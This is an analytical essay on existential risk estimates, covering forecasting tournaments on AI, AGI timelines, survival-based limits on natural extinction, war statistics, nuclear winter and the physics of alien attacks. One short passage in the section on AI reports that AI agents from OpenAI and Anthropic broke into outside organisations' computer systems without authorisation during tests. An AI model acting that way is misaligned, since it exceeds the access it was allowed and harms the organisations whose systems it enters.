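Participants had four months and a financial incentive to persuade each other, but neither side moved much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think that many participants were looking for evidence to support what they already believed. People have less reason to be careful when nobody will be able to prove them wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, which fits this explanation. These believers also overestimated how worried the other participants were.

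The format also hindered discussion. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute announcement, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they no longer remembered the details clearly. The team had about a dozen members, most of them identified only by anonymous usernames. Another participant had learned a lot from conversations about such subjects, but doubted they had ever learned as much from a comment thread.

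The forecasters who were most and least concerned about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators, which may also help explain why discussion did not resolve their long-term disagreement. If two people expect the same things to happen over the next few years, neither has much new evidence to show the other. They can still disagree about what will happen in fifty years, because that depends on general views about technology and human resilience that a few months of discussion are unlikely to change.

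### Forecasts of when AI will arrive

Most recent forecasts are about when powerful AI will exist, not whether it will kill everyone. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% probability that most members of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. To count as AGI, a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

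The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and its members expected more from AI than they had nine months earlier. Some of their forecasts may already have been too cautious. The experts' median forecast was that, by the end of 2026, the best AI model would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert up to 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the research organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours on this measure, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began.

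The AI Futures forecasters have also moved their dates slightly earlier, according to their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). One milestone they forecast is an "Automated Coder", an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An Automated Coder could arrive without any AI system being able or inclined to cause extinction.

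To get from an arrival date to an extinction risk, one has to multiply by a conditional probability. The 2026 panel's answers imply a chance of about 60% that AGI will exist by 2065, because the median expert gave 80% for its arrival this century and, if it does arrive, 75% for its arriving by 2065. The experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI exists by 2070. Combining the two gives

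60% × 6% = 3.6%

The same 2022 experts had put the risk at 2% without any assumption about AGI. The calculation mixes different people and definitions, so it is only an illustration, but it shows that earlier arrival dates have a limited effect unless people also change their minds about the danger. Even if AGI were certain by 2070, the superforecasters' 2022 answers would imply a risk of no more than about 1% by 2100. People can also expect AI to matter a great deal without expecting a disaster. In the 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years.

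### How much riskier is AI than nuclear war?

The ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk is roughly the same across the surveys described so far, but other sources give very different ratios. The disagreement is therefore about the relative size of the two risks as well as how dangerous the world is overall. Many of these other estimates are in Aird's database, including Pamlin and Armstrong's range of 0 to 10% for AI.

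Another set of estimates starts from Metaculus forecasts of the chance that each threat will kill at least 10% or 95% of humanity this century. It combines these forecasts with guesses about how likely the survivors are to die out, which depends on how badly the disaster damages infrastructure and the climate.

| Source | AI | Nuclear war | AI risk ÷ nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford survey, 2008 | 5% | 1% | 5 |
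| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 5 |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | 3% | 0.55% | 5.5 |
| Calculation from Metaculus forecasts | 2.84% | 0.299% | 9.5 |
| Ord, 2020 | 10% | 0.1% | 100 |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | 0–10% | 0.005% | 0–2,000 |

Ord, Pamlin and Armstrong included collapses from which humanity never recovers, while the other rows cover extinction. Ord's nuclear figure is lower than all the others except the superforecasters' and Pamlin and Armstrong's, even though his broader definition should make it higher. In the Metaculus-based calculation, nuclear war accounts for about 7% of the total risk, nearly twelve times its share in Ord's table. AI's share is similar in both, at around 60 to 67%.

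According to Aird, Ord reached his nuclear estimate of 0.1% by multiplying a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war within a century by a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential. The superforecasters gave similar figures, with a 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe and about a 2% chance that it would lead to extinction. Their ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk differs from Ord's because his AI estimate is 26 times theirs. The tournament's experts gave a nuclear estimate more than five times as high as Ord's and an AI estimate less than a third as high.

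Physical modelling can lead to a much lower estimate of the extinction risk from nuclear war. Luke Oman, who helped to model a scenario with 150 million tonnes of soot, estimated a chance of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 that it would leave no survivors. If the superforecasters had applied the higher figure to their 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe, their estimate of that risk would have fallen to 0.0004%. The ratio of AI to nuclear extinction risk would have risen from 5 to about 950, with no change in their estimate for AI.

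Aird warns that many of the people in the database had talked to each other or seen each other's numbers, so more estimates don't necessarily mean more evidence. Some of the estimates are also very casual. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, estimated that failing to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%, then said "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number". The personal estimates voiced in September 2026 need the same caution. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, put the risk from AI at over 10% within ten years. This is far higher than the tournament experts' 3% by 2100, but it is one person's opinion, and a median of 30 people's answers depends less on any one of them.

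### Checking the forecasts

If humans went extinct, no one would be left to score the forecasts, and survival would be only weak evidence of whose forecast was better. The tournament experts' estimate for AI implied a 97% chance of avoiding extinction from that cause by 2100, and the superforecasters' implied 99.62%, so survival to that date would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.03. In March 2022, a few months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly.

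Reciprocal scoring was an attempt to get around the problem. The top-scoring fifth of superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, and the top-scoring fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave 0.24%. Both are well below the medians for their groups. But the scores measure how well people predict each other's opinions. Superforecasters did better mainly because they were good at predicting other superforecasters' answers. Hadshar notes that this could be because they belong to a small community that discusses forecasts a lot.

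Short-term questions test forecasting accuracy, but they don't directly test forecasts of existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Superforecasters had badly underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance in 2022 and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, while experts gave them 24.6%.

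That seems to be a good reason to trust the experts more on AI, but the evidence doesn't extend to forecasts of extinction. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, and individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. More importantly, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy on these short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

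A well-run survey can show what informed people believe, how widely they differ and which assumptions would change their answers. It can't measure how often extinction occurs, and ÓhÉigeartaigh says the risk is deeply uncertain because human extinction would require events that are either very rare or unprecedented. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the experts will have been closer about when AGI arrives, but that won't settle whether it leads to extinction.

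## What the historical record shows

Forecasters can disagree about the risk from AI by a factor of ten, partly because there are no past AI disasters to count. Humans have lived with asteroids and exploding stars for as long as the species has existed, with nuclear weapons since 1945, and with capable AI systems for only a few years. The longer a threat has existed without causing a disaster, the stronger the evidence that such a disaster is rare.

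### The limit on natural extinction

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this reasoning to limit the risk from all natural causes together, including any that nobody has discovered. Suppose these causes produce extinction at a constant rate of r per year. The probability that a species survives for T years is then

e^(−rT)

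where e is about 2.718. For small rates this is almost the same as multiplying (1 − r) by itself T times.

The oldest fossils of anatomically modern humans in Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, so take T to be 200,000. If r were 0.000069, or roughly 1 in 14,000, then rT would be 13.8 and humans would have had only a one in a million chance of lasting this long. At 1 in 87,000 a year they would have had a 1 in 10 chance, and at 1 in 100 million they would almost certainly have survived. The fact that they did survive therefore favours the lowest of these rates over the highest by a million to one. Starting the record earlier gives stricter limits:

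| Start of the record | Years survived | Yearly rate that gives a 1 in 10 chance of surviving | Yearly rate that gives a 1 in a million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

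A rate of 1 in 14,000 a year is about 0.7% per century, and 1 in 87,000 is about 0.1%. The 0.7% figure is higher than the tournament superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100. Anyone who accepts that estimate and wants to rank natural threats below AI therefore has to use one of the less certain limits or look at how often particular natural disasters happen.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list one impact by an asteroid at least five kilometres across every 6 million years, one dangerous supernova every 100 million years and one dangerous gamma-ray burst every 170 million years. Together, these events happen about once every 5.5 million years, a probability of 1 in 55,000 per century, and some of them would leave survivors. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks dangerous supernovae and gamma-ray bursts are even rarer, but this hardly changes the total because asteroid impacts make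 up most of it.

Large volcanic eruptions are much more common. By one estimate, an eruption that ejects more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happens once every 17,000 years. If each of these eruptions had a high chance of killing everyone, humans would probably have died out long ago. The most severe eruption of the past 2 million years happened 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

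The limit applies only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen. Modern conditions can make a natural hazard worse, for example if a government mistakes a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack or air travel spreads a disease that would once have stayed local. The old record is still useful in these cases, because anyone who claims that a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year has to explain how modern life made such diseases at least 14 times as dangerous.

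### Can survivors learn from their own survival?

The historical record is a biased guide to extinction risk because nobody would be here to study it if humans had died out. Scientists will always find that their own species survived, however dangerous its past. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) made an early attempt to measure this bias with an "anthropic overconfidence parameter". When the parameter is far above 1, the past is nearly useless as a guide to the risk.

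Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much difference the objection could make. They assumed that a species must take a further step, such as developing language or writing, before it can study its own past. In their simplest model, this step has the same chance of happening each year. Even if that chance is extremely small, the limit of 1 in 87,000 rises only to about 1 in 53,000, and the limit of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

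The effect is small because a high extinction rate would also change what survivors see. Suppose species like ours typically lasted only 1,000 years. A few would still develop science, but nearly all of them would have done so unusually quickly. Their scientists would find about 1,000 years of history behind them, so finding 200,000 years would still be very surprising.

The reply fails if science always takes the same time to develop. If every species needed exactly 200,000 years to develop science, all scientists would find that their species had survived at least that long, whatever the risk had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider a fixed time implausible because so much of human development depended on chance. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. If some groups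 were more than 100,000 years ahead of others, the whole species could presumably have developed faster too.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is needed in the first place. People know two things: humans have survived for T years, and they have developed science within that time. The probability of both is

F × e^(−rT)

where F is the probability that a species which survives for T years develops science by then. F doesn't depend on the extinction rate, so it cancels out when one compares two rates, and the original limits stand. The correction went wrong by taking it for granted that humans would develop science at some point. Getting that far is itself evidence of a low extinction rate, because species with a high rate seldom do.

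Thomas illustrates the point with a study of diet. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns almost nothing about whether the diet is healthy, because the search was for people who had already lived to 100. If the researcher had chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had lived to 100, that would be strong evidence. The objection depends on humanity being like the first group, but nobody chose Earth because it had survivors.

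The same dispute affects how people count disasters that only sometimes kill everyone. In a 2010 example from Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, each period has a 50% chance of a giant eruption, and life has a 10% chance of surviving it. Survivors would find eruptions in only about one period in 11, so they would underestimate the frequency by a factor of 5.5. Thomas accepts the arithmetic but points out that such a planet would be unlikely to have any survivors. Life would have a 55% chance of getting through each period and about a 1 in 156,000 chance of getting through 20. People on a planet with a long history and few eruptions should therefore conclude that eruptions are rare.

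This last argument depends on a disputed question about how to treat evidence about who one is. Thomas says that a human and a Martian who both know Earth's history should draw the same conclusion about the risk, even though only the Martian could have lived to see humanity die out. That seems right, but the ranking doesn't depend on it, because the limits on the risk of natural extinction change very little under either view unless science takes a nearly fixed time to develop.

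### Does the limit cover an alien attack?

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' formula works for any cause with a constant rate, including alien attacks, which they do not discuss. If aliens were as likely to attack in the Stone Age as they are now, the yearly probability that they wipe out humanity is also probably below 1 in 87,000. The limit is far stricter for aliens or machines that destroy every planet with life. Life on Earth has lasted for nearly 4 billion years, so the same 1 in 10 standard puts the rate of such attacks below about 1 in 1.7 billion a year.

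The limit does not hold for a reactive attack, one launched only after the attackers have detected humanity. If they could detect humans only by their radio signals or spacecraft, the relevant record is about a century long. At a yearly risk of 2.3%, humanity would still have a 1 in 10 chance of surviving that century, and the chance of an attack in the next one would be 90%. There is no good reason to think the danger is that high, but humanity's survival so far does not rule it out. Even the past century counts as evidence only if the attackers are close enough to have had time to respond.

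### How deadly wars can become

Humanity has long survived the risk of natural extinction, but it also has a long history of deadly wars. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) analyses 95 interstate wars that began from 1823 to 2003 and caused at least 1,000 battle deaths each. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. The deadliest was the Second World War, with 16.6 million battle deaths, excluding civilians.

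The sizes of these wars have what statisticians call a heavy tail, which means that extremely large events are rare but much less rare than in a bell curve. Among wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, Clauset found that the probability of a war of size x is roughly proportional to

x^(−1.53)

The share of wars that exceed a given size x then falls in proportion to x^(−0.53), so wars at least ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times as rare. To show how strange such a distribution is, Clauset imagines that American heights followed a power law with the same average as today. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring people one by one could go a long time without meeting a giant, and would badly underestimate the average until then.

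This makes it hard to tell whether large wars have become rarer. Political scientists call the period since the Second World War the "long peace". Clauset defined a large war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were ten from 1914 to 1939, but only five from 1940 to 2003. He then simulated many histories in which the risk of war never changed, and 62% of them contained a stretch at least as long and peaceful as the one after 1940. By his calculation, the long peace would have to last about another hundred years before anyone could be confident that it wasn't due to luck.

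Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts over about two thousand years and found no trend in the number of conflicts over the last 500 years, the period with more reliable data. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) found no decline in the sizes of wars between 1816 and 2007, although wars had not become more severe as the population grew.

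Other statisticians do find a change. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) identifies a date after which battle deaths follow a different pattern, then combines this with changes in how often writers used words such as "anti-war". This works only if both changes happened at the same time, which the paper calls a strong assumption. *Pi-Change* (2026) looks at wars within states as well as between them, and its results also favour a long peace. But the researchers set 1914 and 1939 as likely turning points before running their algorithm, so it did not find those dates independently.

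Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Clauset uses the absolute number of deaths because the world's population has grown so fast that dividing by it almost always makes war appear to decline. This is a sensible choice for studying what causes wars, but extinction depends on the share of humanity that dies, so deaths per head are relevant here too. The record of 95 wars is too small to settle whether a change has happened. Clauset allows for a real change since 1945, as long as it was not dramatic.

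If the risk has not changed, his model gives a 43% chance per century of at least one war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War. Not everyone is a soldier, so the curve for battle deaths has to end somewhere below the world's population of 8 billion. Continuing it to 8 billion deaths anyway would give a probability of about 2% per century, or 2 in 10,000 a year. Another extrapolation from the deaths of combatants in past wars gives a yearly probability of extinction of about 6 in 100 trillion, which is lower by a factor of about three billion. War statistics are therefore a reasonable guide to the risk of another world war, but nearly useless for estimating the risk of extinction.

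### Nuclear near misses

A nuclear exchange has been possible only since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb and became the second country with nuclear weapons. None has happened in those 77 years. Under the survival formula, that record makes a yearly risk of nuclear war above about 3% hard to believe. It does little to distinguish a risk of 1% from one of 0.01%, because 77 years without nuclear war are only about twice as likely at the lower rate (99%) as at the higher one (46%).

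The *Lancet* commissioners' count of 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010 shows that the danger was real, but not how close each one came to war. A long list of close calls can be evidence that safeguards are often needed or that they work well. If every close call had carried a 10% chance of war, the chance of avoiding war in all 21 would still have been about 1 in 10. If safeguards had reduced the risk to 0.1% each time, the chance of avoiding war would have been about 98%.

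John F. Kennedy gave the most famous estimate for a single crisis, putting the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Snyder-Beattie and colleagues combined the lower figure with an assumed 0.1% chance that a nuclear war would cause extinction. This gives a 1 in 3,000 chance of extinction that year, more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the yearly risk from all natural causes.

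The comparison is useful, but 1962 was exceptionally dangerous. Spread over the 77 years since 1949, the same risk would average about 1 in 230,000 a year, which is below the limit of 1 in 87,000 but still above the stricter limit from the genus *Homo*. The comparison also depends on Kennedy's guess and on the 0.1% figure, for which there are no past cases.

Estimates for the present are lower than Kennedy's. The survival model in *When Communication Enables Catastrophe* used roughly 0.1% to 1% a year. In January 2024, Metaculus users gave a 29% chance that someone would detonate a nuclear weapon as an act of war before 2050, which is about 1.3% a year. That forecast includes the use of a single weapon, so it doesn't imply a higher risk of a large war than the model does.

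### From nuclear war to extinction

According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, a catastrophe would have to kill nearly everyone in every kind of environment and leave the survivors unable to feed themselves or have children to cause extinction. The blast and fire of a nuclear war could not do this, so the argument that nuclear war could cause extinction depends on nuclear winter.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) describes these effects as a sequence. Weapons start fires, the fires produce soot, some of the soot reaches the stratosphere, the climate cools, and food production falls. Each step adds uncertainty. The National Academies committee considered the fires, their emissions, and the effects on ecosystems and society the least certain parts. It set out four scenarios for others to model, from a single detonation to an exchange of 2,000 warheads, but did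 no modelling of its own. The study excluded radioactive fallout.

Scientists largely agree that a large amount of soot in the upper atmosphere would cause severe cooling, but they disagree about whether a nuclear war would put that much there. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes a division between researchers at universities and civilian agencies, who mostly expect severe effects, and those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, who mostly don't. He suspects that the laboratories' interests have influenced their judgement, since nuclear winter would make a first strike self-defeating. Those interests are a reason to check the laboratories' work closely, but they aren't evidence about how high smoke would rise.

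The two sides' estimates of how much soot reaches the stratosphere per kiloton of explosive differ by a factor of nearly 70 when adjusted to a common basis. If the low estimates are right, even a big war might have a limited effect on the climate.

New simulations don't necessarily help with this step. *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar* (Piacente, 2026) reports on a University of Exeter study of a nuclear conflict on the border between Ukraine and Russia. The simulation begins with 5 million tonnes of soot already in the stratosphere, an amount the researchers assumed and did not derive from the fires. The northern hemisphere cools by about 1°C on average in the first year, with drops of up to 5°C in parts of Russia, and the disruption lasts about six years.

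The atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, a leading proponent of the nuclear winter theory, writes in the abstract for a Stanford lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), that estimates of the death toll from nuclear war range from nobody to the entire population. Explosions in cities could kill hundreds of millions, and he thinks environmental changes and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027, but a better climate model would still not show how people would behave. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could disrupt food, water, power and trade far from the explosions.

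#### A very low estimate

One calculation puts the near-term risk of extinction from nuclear war at about 1 in 170 billion a year, far below anything in the surveys. It starts with three factors: a 1.31% yearly chance of a nuclear detonation in war, a 4.22% chance that this leads to a global shortage of calories, and a one in a million chance that such a shortage causes extinction. Their product is

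0.0131 × 0.0422 × 0.000001 ≈ 5.5 in 10 billion

The calculation then takes the geometric mean of this figure and the 6 in 100 trillion from past wars, which makes the result nearly 100 times smaller.

The second factor is the most carefully argued and relies on a food model by Xia and colleagues. In that model, 47 million tonnes of soot would leave an average of 2,380 calories per person per day, and 150 million tonnes would leave 1,080. These averages assume that people share food equally, eat the crops now fed to animals and waste nothing at home. Under those assumptions, a global shortage begins at about 84 million tonnes, nearly 17 times the amount in the Exeter simulation. Unequal sharing would kill more people but make extinction less likely, because some countries would still have plenty. In the model, Australia would produce 24% more food than normal in the second year after the release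 of 150 million tonnes.

The third factor is much weaker. It is based on the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, which implies a one in a million chance of extinction in an ordinary year, and the year after a nuclear war would not be ordinary. Luke Oman's estimate for the most severe soot scenario was 10 to 100 times higher. Using his higher figure, without averaging in past wars, gives about 1 in 18 million per year, or 1 in 180,000 per century.

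Even this revised figure is 180 times lower than Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000, which also covers collapses without recovery. No historical case shows how often survivors of a worldwide collapse would rebuild. The low estimate is a good reason to doubt that nuclear war would kill everyone, but a much weaker reason to dismiss it as an existential risk.

### What there is to count for AI

No AI system has caused a global catastrophe, so there is no frequency to measure. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computer systems without authorisation during tests. These incidents are evidence that agents can act outside the limits their developers intended and do real harm. But they are not enough to estimate how likely such behaviour is to end in extinction, because no known incident of this kind has grown into a global disaster and nobody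 knows what fraction would.

For every class, the last column of the table gives the yearly probability at which humanity would have had a 1 in 10 chance of getting through the whole period without the event.

| Event | Period without it | Related events on record | Upper limit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from natural causes | 200,000 years | 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years | about 0.001% |
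| Nuclear war between states | 77 years | 95 interstate wars and 21 nuclear close calls | about 3% |
| Alien attack provoked by radio | about 100 years | none | about 2.3% |
| Global catastrophe caused by AI | about 4 years of widely used chatbots | unauthorised actions by AI agents | about 44% |

These are upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it, and only the first is low enough to be useful for a ranking. The limits fall slowly with time. Another century without nuclear war would lower the limit for nuclear war to about 1.3% a year, and the chance that such a war would cause extinction would still have to be estimated separately.

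## How interstellar distances limit alien threats

The distances between stars are evidence that an alien attack in the next century is unlikely. They are better evidence than the lack of an attack during humanity's first century or so of using radio, which is too short a record to support that conclusion. Nothing travels faster than light, and even the nearest stars are several light years away, so aliens who learn about humanity today can't arrive soon. AI and war involve no such delay, because the computers, missiles and people are already on Earth.

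The speed limit is the firmest step in this argument. It follows from Einstein's theory of relativity. In *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, Reiss and Feng (2025) explain that getting around it would take either an enormous amount of exotic matter or a change to the accepted laws of gravity. Relativity lets fast travellers age more slowly, so passengers on a ship that kept accelerating at a comfortable rate could reach the centre of the galaxy in 21 years of their own time. But more than 20,000 years would pass on Earth during the trip, and only the time on Earth matters for predicting when aliens could arrive here.

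### How long a journey takes

A craft that travels d light years at a fraction v of the speed of light needs d/v years. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is 4.2 light years away. The space probe Voyager 1 is leaving the solar system at about 17 kilometres per second and would need about 75,000 years to cover that distance. At a tenth of the speed of light, the journey would take 42 years. These figures leave out the time a craft needs to speed up and slow down.

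A reactive attack involves two journeys. A signal from Earth first has to reach the aliens, which takes d/c years. Their craft then has to come here, which takes another d/v years. The earliest arrival, counted from when the signal left Earth, is

t = d/c + d/v

If aliens ten light years away had craft that travel at 0.1c, they would reach us 110 years after we sent a signal, because the signal would take 10 years to reach them and the trip would take 100. Any time they spent noticing the signal, deciding what to do or building the craft would add to that total.

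The formula also shows how far away the attackers could live. Siraj and Loeb (2021), in *Intelligent Responses to Our Technological Signals*, and Wandel (2022), in *The Fermi Paradox revisited*, both use it in this form to study replies and visits from aliens, whether hostile or friendly:

d = t ÷ (1/c + 1/v)

Earth's first broadcasts to escape into space are about 100 years old, so an attack within the next 100 years would come at most about 200 years after them (t = 200). If the attackers travel at 0.1c, the maximum distance d they could come from is 200 ÷ 11, or about 18 light years. If they travel at the speed of light, it is 200 ÷ 2, or 100 light years. Aliens more than 100 light years away could not reach Earth by then in response to human radio signals, however advanced they were.

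The number of stars in range grows with the cube of the distance. Wandel gives a local density of about 0.004 stars per cubic light year, which puts roughly 100 stars within 18 light years and 17,000 within 100 light years. Siraj and Loeb's density for Sun-like stars implies only about 2 in the smaller range and 360 in the larger one.

| Speed of craft | Time to travel 4.2 light years | Range for a reactive attack in the next 100 years | Stars in range |
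|---|---|---|---|
| 17 km/s (Voyager 1) | 75,000 years | 0.01 light years | none |
| 0.1c | 42 years | 18 light years | about 100 |
| 0.2c | 21 years | 33 light years | about 600 |
| 0.5c | 8.4 years | 67 light years | about 5,000 |
| Speed of light | 4.2 years | 100 light years | about 17,000 |

The delay also makes a reactive attack risky for the attackers. Turchin and Denkenberger discuss this problem in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* (2018), citing Korhonen's work on interstellar war. If aliens 100 light years away detect a broadcast and send craft at a tenth of the speed of light, the craft arrive 1,100 years after the broadcast left Earth. The attackers would have to guess what weapons humans had developed in the meantime.

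### Could aliens in range detect Earth?

The calculation so far assumes that any aliens in range would notice Earth's signals. In *Earth Detecting Earth*, Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by asking how far away humans could detect a copy of present-day Earth, using instruments that exist or are in development.

| Sign of technology on Earth | Greatest distance for detection |
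|---|---|
| Planetary radar | 12,000 light years |
| Transmissions to distant spacecraft | 65 light years |
| Nitrogen dioxide pollution | 5.7 light years |
| Mobile phone networks | 4.0 light years |
| City lights | 0.036 light years |

At 18 light years, only planetary radar and transmissions to spacecraft would be detectable, and at 100 light years, only the radar. Astronomers use planetary radar to study asteroids and planets by bouncing powerful radio beams off them. The beams are narrow, and Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues (2013), in *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space*, compare them to pins on a pincushion. The Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico, which sent the strongest beams, transmitted for about 2% of the year. To detect a beam, aliens would have to be in its path and looking toward Earth when it arrived.

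Everyday radio leakage is easier to catch because it is continuous, but it is much weaker. *Opportunity Lost in Searching for Technosignatures* (2026) describes the same trade-off in the search for alien signals. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) estimates that the leakage would be detectable from a few light years away at best, whereas Haqq-Misra and colleagues calculated about 50 light years for a television station's carrier wave. Carrier waves concentrate their power in a very narrow band of frequencies, and the calculation assumes a receiver with a collecting area of one square kilometre. Broadcasters have since been moving to digital transmission, which puts less of the power into the carrier wave.

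These distances are not firm limits, because aliens might have better telescopes. A signal's intensity falls with the square of the distance, so a telescope 100 times as sensitive can detect the same signal 10 times as far away. To pick up mobile phone networks at 100 light years, aliens would need instruments about 600 times as sensitive as those in the study, which seems well within the ability of a civilization that can build starships.

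The date of the first detectable signal matters more. The strongest radars came decades after the first broadcasts. If no signal sent before the 1960s was strong enough for aliens to notice, t is about 160 years instead of 200, and the ranges shrink to about 15 light years at 0.1c and 80 light years at the speed of light.

The deliberate messages sent so far have added little to the danger of attracting aliens, though people who worry about that danger often object to them. The messages were brief, and most were much weaker than the radars. Haqq-Misra and colleagues estimated that one such project, Lone Signal, would be detectable only within 1.5 light years, less than halfway to Proxima Centauri. Even if a very powerful message were sent today, craft responding at a tenth of the speed of light could reach Earth within the next century only if they came from within 9 light years, a region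 with about a dozen stars.

### How likely is a civilisation in range?

Whether anyone lives around these stars depends on how common civilisations are, which nobody knows. Haqq-Misra and colleagues list published estimates for the Milky Way that range from 1 (only humanity) to 10,000. If 10,000 civilisations were spread evenly through the galaxy, they estimate that the nearest would be about 2,500 light years away. Even at the speed of light, a reply to a signal from Earth would arrive about 5,000 years after the signal left.

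The nearest civilisation could be closer by luck. The Milky Way has about 250 billion stars, so 10,000 civilisations would mean one for every 25 million stars. The chance of at least one among the 100 stars within 18 light years would be about 1 in 250,000, and among the 17,000 stars within 100 light years about 1 in 1,500. With a million civilisations, the chances would be 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 15. The ranges come from well-tested physics, but any probability of an attack also depends on the number of civilisations, which is very uncertain.

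Siraj and Loeb treated Earth as typical of Earth-like planets around Sun-like stars and assumed that every civilisation that detects humans replies. They then calculated when even a generous upper limit on the number of replies would reach one. At the 95% level, people should expect no radio reply for about 2,600 years after the invention of radio, no probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light for 8,100 years, and no chemically powered probe for 1.1 million years.

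Those waiting times are less certain than they look, because they rest on a single example of a technological civilisation. They also leave out red dwarfs, the small, dim stars that make up about three quarters of all stars. If civilisations often arise around red dwarfs, a reply could come much sooner, though the earliest arrival time for any particular star would not change.

### How much warning would there be?

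If astronomers could see the attackers leave, the light from the launch would reach Earth before the craft did. The warning time is the difference between the two journeys:

warning = d/v − d/c = d(1/v − 1/c)

If the craft leave from 1,000 light years away at 0.5c, they take 2,000 years to arrive and the light from their launch takes 1,000, so people on Earth have 1,000 years of warning. At 0.99c the craft take about 1,010 years, which leaves only about 10 years of warning. A launch at 0.99c from 18 light years away leaves about two months.

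An attack that comes with little warning could still be far in the future. If aliens 1,000 light years away reacted to Earth's first broadcasts by sending craft at 0.99c, the craft would arrive about 1,900 years from now. A reactive attack could come both soon and with little warning only if the aliens were close and their craft very fast.

The formula also assumes that astronomers notice the launch and understand what it is. If they missed it, the craft would be hard to find later, and a fast one could arrive without warning. Sheikh and colleagues calculated that the Arecibo radar could have detected a silent, highly reflective balloon 41 metres across at up to 0.145 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. That calculation assumes an hour of observation, but a craft at 0.1c would cover the distance in about 12 minutes. Avi Loeb writes in *Discovering Extraterrestrials Offers Benefits,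 Not An Existential Risk* that the software astronomers use to monitor the sky would miss objects moving at a large fraction of the speed of light.

### Can anyone build craft this fast?

No human spacecraft has come close to 0.1c. The energy needed isn't out of reach, though. Wandel says that bringing a one-tonne probe to that speed would take more than 10,000 times the world's yearly energy production, but this appears to be an arithmetical slip. The kinetic energy is

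½mv² = ½ × 1,000 kg × (30,000,000 m/s)² = 4.5 × 10¹⁷ joules

or less than a thousandth of the roughly 6 × 10²⁰ joules that people use in a year. A real launch would need more, because no launcher is perfectly efficient. At 0.99c the same probe would carry about 5.5 × 10²⁰ joules, nearly a year's worth of the world's energy.

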